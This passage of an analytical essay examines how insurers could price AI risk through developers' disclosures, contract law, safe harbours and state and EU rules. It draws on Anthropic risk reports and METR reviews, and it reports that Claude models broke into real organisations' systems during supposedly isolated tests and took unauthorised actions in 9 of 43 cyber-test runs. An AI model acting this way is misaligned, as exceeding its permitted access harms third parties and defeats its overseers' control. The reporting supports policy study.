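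Suppose equal numbers of retailers run refund agents that fail once, twice and three times in 1,000, and each retailer has an audited test result showing its rate. An insurer that sees no results charges everyone $500,000. The safest retailers therefore show theirs and pay $250,000. The insurer now knows that the remaining retailers average 2.5 failures and charges them $625,000, so those with 2 failures show their results too and pay $500,000. Only the retailers with 3 failures still withhold their results, so the insurer can infer their rate and charges them $750,000, as it would if they had disclosed it.

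### When silence tells an insurer little

This chain of disclosures stops early if disclosing is expensive. If showing a result cost $150,000, the retailers with 2 failures would stay silent, because disclosing would bring their total to $650,000, more than the $625,000 they would pay otherwise. If it cost $300,000, even the safest retailers would stay silent, and the insurer would learn nothing.

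The main drawback of disclosure for an AI developer is probably that its rivals could learn from it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, but a company with something to hide could give the same one.

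Silence is also hard to interpret when the customer may have nothing to disclose, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose half of the retailers in each group have never tested their agents. If the tested retailers with 3 failures say nothing, the insurer can't distinguish them from the untested ones. The silent retailers average 2.25 failures, so each pays $562,500. Tested retailers with fewer failures still gain by disclosing their results, but those with 3 failures each save $187,500 by staying silent.

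Developers often don't know what has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them in July. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. If an insurer had asked in early August how many such incidents there had been, Anthropic could honestly have answered three.

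Compulsory disclosure doesn't fully solve this problem, because a company that must reveal every result may decide not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) analysed this in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. When disclosure is voluntary, an untested retailer in the example can expect to save $125,000 by testing, since it can show a good result and hide a bad one. If it had to disclose every result, its average premium would be $500,000 whether or not it tested. It would pay for a test only if it wanted the result for another reason, such as fixing the agent. A disclosure law for AI must therefore also require testing.

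### The duty to tell an insurer the truth

In England, the Insurance Act 2015 already requires a business buying insurance to make a "fair presentation of the risk". It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask more questions. What it ought to know includes whatever a reasonable search of its own information would reveal, so a developer can't claim it didn't know about a test report in its own files.

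Under the Act, a statement of fact must be substantially correct, but a statement of expectation or belief only has to be made in good faith. A developer's estimate of the probability of failure next year is largely a statement of belief. An insurer could therefore act much more easily against a developer that hid a bad test result than against one that interpreted its results too optimistically.

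American rules vary by state. California's Insurance Code requires each side to disclose, in good faith, the material facts that it knows and the other side can't find out. An insurer there can rescind the policy even if the customer left something out by accident. In New York, a false statement matters only if the insurer would have refused the contract had it known the truth. In some other states, there must also be an intent to deceive, or a link between the false statement and the loss.

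Under English law, if the customer misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the customer did so carelessly or innocently, and the insurer would only have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce each claim in proportion to the premium it missed. American insurers that rescind a policy normally return the premium. The table applies these remedies to the retailer that reports 1 failure in 1,000 when the true rate is 2 in 1,000.

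| What happens | Premium | Expected losses the retailer bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer reports honestly | $500,000 | None | $500,000 |
| Nobody discovers the false report | $250,000 | None | $250,000 |
| English insurer discovers a careless report | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| English insurer proves a deliberate lie | $250,000 | $400,000 | $650,000 |
| American insurer rescinds and returns the premium | None | $400,000 | $400,000 |

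On average, lying costs the retailer more than honesty only when the lie is proven, and the chance of discovery must be above 62.5% to deter it. These totals don't include the value of being protected in a bad year. A small company that one loss could ruin has much more to fear from losing its cover than a large one does.

The economic argument for this duty is that an insurer can investigate only the customers who claim. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million when an agent destroys a database, and investigating each deployer costs $50,000. Investigating all of them before the sale would cost $50 million, while investigating only the ten or so who claim in a year would cost about $500,000.

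Dixit (2000), in *Adverse Selection and Insurance with Uberrima Fides* ("utmost good faith"), added such checks to Rothschild and Stiglitz's model and found that they could improve on its contracts. In the earlier example, a safe deployer had to leave $6.4 million of a $10 million loss uninsured to prove that it was safe. It could buy more cover if a riskier deployer that lied might lose its policy. At fair rates, a deployer with a 3% risk saves $200,000 by claiming to have a 1% risk. If the insurer investigates a share v of claims and always detects the lie, the deployer loses v × $300,000 of expected cover, so lying costs more than it saves once v is above two-thirds.

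An insurer may not keep its promise to investigate. If every customer were honest, investigations would find nothing and the insurer would want to stop paying for them, which would make lying safe again. Picard (2009) analyses this problem in *Costly Risk Verification without Commitment in Competitive Insurance Markets*, where some customers may lie and the insurer checks only some claims. If an investigation costs $50,000, checking a $10 million claim is worthwhile when more than one claimant in 200 has lied. For a retailer with $400,000 of claims in a year, more than one in eight must have lied. A duty to disclose should therefore work better for large losses than for routine ones.

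Cancelling a policy after a claim can also leave victims unpaid, as the agreement that ended the Travelers case could have done. Compulsory motor insurance in Britain avoids this by generally requiring insurers to pay people injured by a driver who lied to get cover. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for AI would protect the public, but an insurer can't recover $10 billion from a developer that has only $1 billion. Insurers would therefore have to do more of their checking before selling a policy, which would give up much of the saving that Dixit and Picard describe.

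### When a risk estimate becomes evidence

An honest estimate written for an insurer can end up as evidence in court, just as a developer's answers to Trout's survey could. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, calculated in a memo that deaths in fuel-fed fires were costing the company about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

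One verdict could be an accident, but Viscusi (2000) found a similar reaction in an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis*. The participants tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives the measure would save.

Suppose a deployer has a 2% chance of a $10 million loss, and having written down an estimate of that risk would add $20 million in punitive damages if the loss occurred. Writing the estimate down then costs the deployer $400,000 on average, twice the $200,000 it already expects to lose. California doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so the deployer would bear this cost itself. The contracts described earlier that reward an honest report could rarely pay enough to make up for it.

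A written estimate can also help a defendant by showing that it took a danger seriously and acted on it. A company has the most to fear from its estimate if it recorded a high risk and deployed its system without doing much about it, and an insurer would especially want that company to disclose the estimate.

### Protecting companies that report

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to recommend safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report risks in good faith. The concern is that after a developer finds a danger and before it has a fix, the threat of lawsuits or a scandal gives it a strong reason to hide the finding, even if others could use the warning.

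The workshop also favoured tiered disclosure. The public would see the main conclusions, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and figures that might help an attacker. An insurer would need to be in the trusted group, since the main conclusions aren't enough to set a premium.

The main objection is that legal protection can weaken the reason to be careful. Weil criticises SB 813, a failed California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, because a developer would then do only what certification required and neglect other ways to reduce risk. Suppose the deployer with the 2% risk could halve it by spending $50,000, which would save $100,000 in expected damages. If a certificate protected it from all damages, the deployer would no longer have that reason to spend the money.

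A narrower safe harbour would protect the report but leave the company liable for the harm. The deployer would still owe $10 million after a failure, so the $50,000 precaution would still be worthwhile. American patient safety law works roughly like this. Since 2005 hospitals have been able to send analyses of medical errors to approved organisations without having to give them to most plaintiffs, but this protection doesn't cover the patient's medical records. An AI law could similarly protect a risk estimate sent to an insurer, but not the underlying test results and logs.

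Victims would still lose the use of the estimate, which can be the best evidence that a developer knew of a danger. Weil's plan for punitive damages would be harder to apply without it. The protection could end if the developer had lied in the report, which would also give developers a reason to be accurate.

Jackson et al. and Trout et al. both point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that could punish them. Trout et al. would create an anonymous AI version at NIST, the US standards agency, and make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents. Anonymous reports could help insurers estimate how often a type of failure occurs across the market, but they wouldn't help an insurer decide what to charge a particular developer, because they would leave out the developer's name.

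### What governments require developers to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct American attempt to make developers disclose catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

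SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. The company described earlier, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, would save $1 million in premium by reporting that chance as zero. Under Chen's formula, a single $1 million fine would deter the company only if its false report were certain to be discovered.

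New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an AI oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's insurers. Officials there could eventually compare what a developer tells the state with what it tells its insurer, if the law lets them share the information.

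The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a probability. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the likelihood and severity of systemic risks, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. But the estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and it can be purely qualitative. Jackson and colleagues add that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that SB 53 also leaves the methods largely open. Two developers could therefore comply fully and still produce estimates that an insurer couldn't compare.

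The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, relies on auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies will choose their own auditors, the arrangement Weil warns about.

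Developers that sell shares to the public face stricter liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. American law protects many forecasts by public companies, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

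However, securities law protects investors, not the people a model might harm. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its size. To someone with $10,000 of shares, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a disaster wipes out the company is an expected loss of $1, even if the same disaster could cost everyone else trillions of dollars. A company can also satisfy much of its duty to disclose by describing a danger without saying how likely it is.

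### What reviewers learned from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed risk assessments in the industry, and METR's reviews of them allow a rare comparison between public statements and private evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

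In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

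Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and after seeing them METR thought less of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would have suggested. An insurer that gave a discount for monitoring based only on that report would probably have given too large a discount.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. METR has since gained more independence. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

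A second comparison concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the increase at less than a factor of two, and Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

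"Less than two" was probably Anthropic's honest best guess, so a law against false statements would be unlikely to cover it. But readers couldn't tell from the wording how close the estimate was to the threshold. An insurer that charged more above a factor of two would want the estimate and its margin of error, rather than a statement of whether the company thought the factor was above or below two.

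Outside review can lead to corrections. METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic also volunteers some unflattering facts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several from the August report, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. An insurer that set premiums by counting published problems would charge the most candid developer the most and encourage other developers to publish less.

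### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

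*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

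Nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A developer needs to protect secrets, including ones that could help an attacker. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, and an insurer could not see what they left out.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators or insurers as recipients of these reports. An insurance contract could name the staff who may answer the insurer's questions and bar the developer from punishing them for honest answers.

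### Looking for a probability an insurer could use

None of these reports gives a probability of catastrophe that an insurer could put into a premium. Anthropic expresses its main conclusions in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that by August 2026 Anthropic had moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". An insurer would want to raise the premium after that change, but couldn't tell whether to raise it by 10% or tenfold.

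The uncertainty grows when an argument combines several verbal estimates of probability. Anthropic calls severe, widespread and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 75%. If a model misaligned in this way would always cause a disaster unless someone stopped it, the chance of a disaster would be between 0.025% and 2.5%. For a $10 billion loss, the expected loss would be between $2.5 million and $250 million.

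Developers do publish failure rates from tests, but these rarely match what a policy would cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The testers had asked the model, with its usual cyber safeguards off, to break into a simulated network, so the figure is of little use for pricing insurance on a retailer's refund agent. The Institute published an account of the incident first, on August 4, and Anthropic's assessment followed in October.

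The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. If so, forcing developers to publish more of these results would help insurers less than agreeing on what to measure.

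Developers could usefully forecast their number of serious incidents, using a definition that an outside body applies to all of them. If a developer forecast two per quarter, or eight a year, and the forecast was right, it would have 16 or more in a year less than 1% of the time. Honest developers would sometimes be wrong, but some of their forecasts should be too high and others too low. If most developers' forecasts were too low year after year, insurers could reasonably suspect bias.

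This test fails if developers hide incidents, so someone else has to look for them too. Suppose a developer discloses 12 incidents, and an evaluator independently searches the same logs and finds 10, of which 8 are on the developer's list. The developer disclosed 80% of what the evaluator found, which suggests there were about 15 incidents in all. The true number could be higher if some incidents are so well hidden that both searches miss them. Anthropic's second search for cybersecurity incidents was a check like this, but the company ran both searches itself and used Claude to review what the second one flagged.

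A safe harbour would also help test whether developers withhold incident reports. If reports doubled in the months after it took effect while the evaluator's own count of incidents stayed the same, developers had probably been holding reports back, and insurers shouldn't treat the increase as a sign that AI had become more dangerous.
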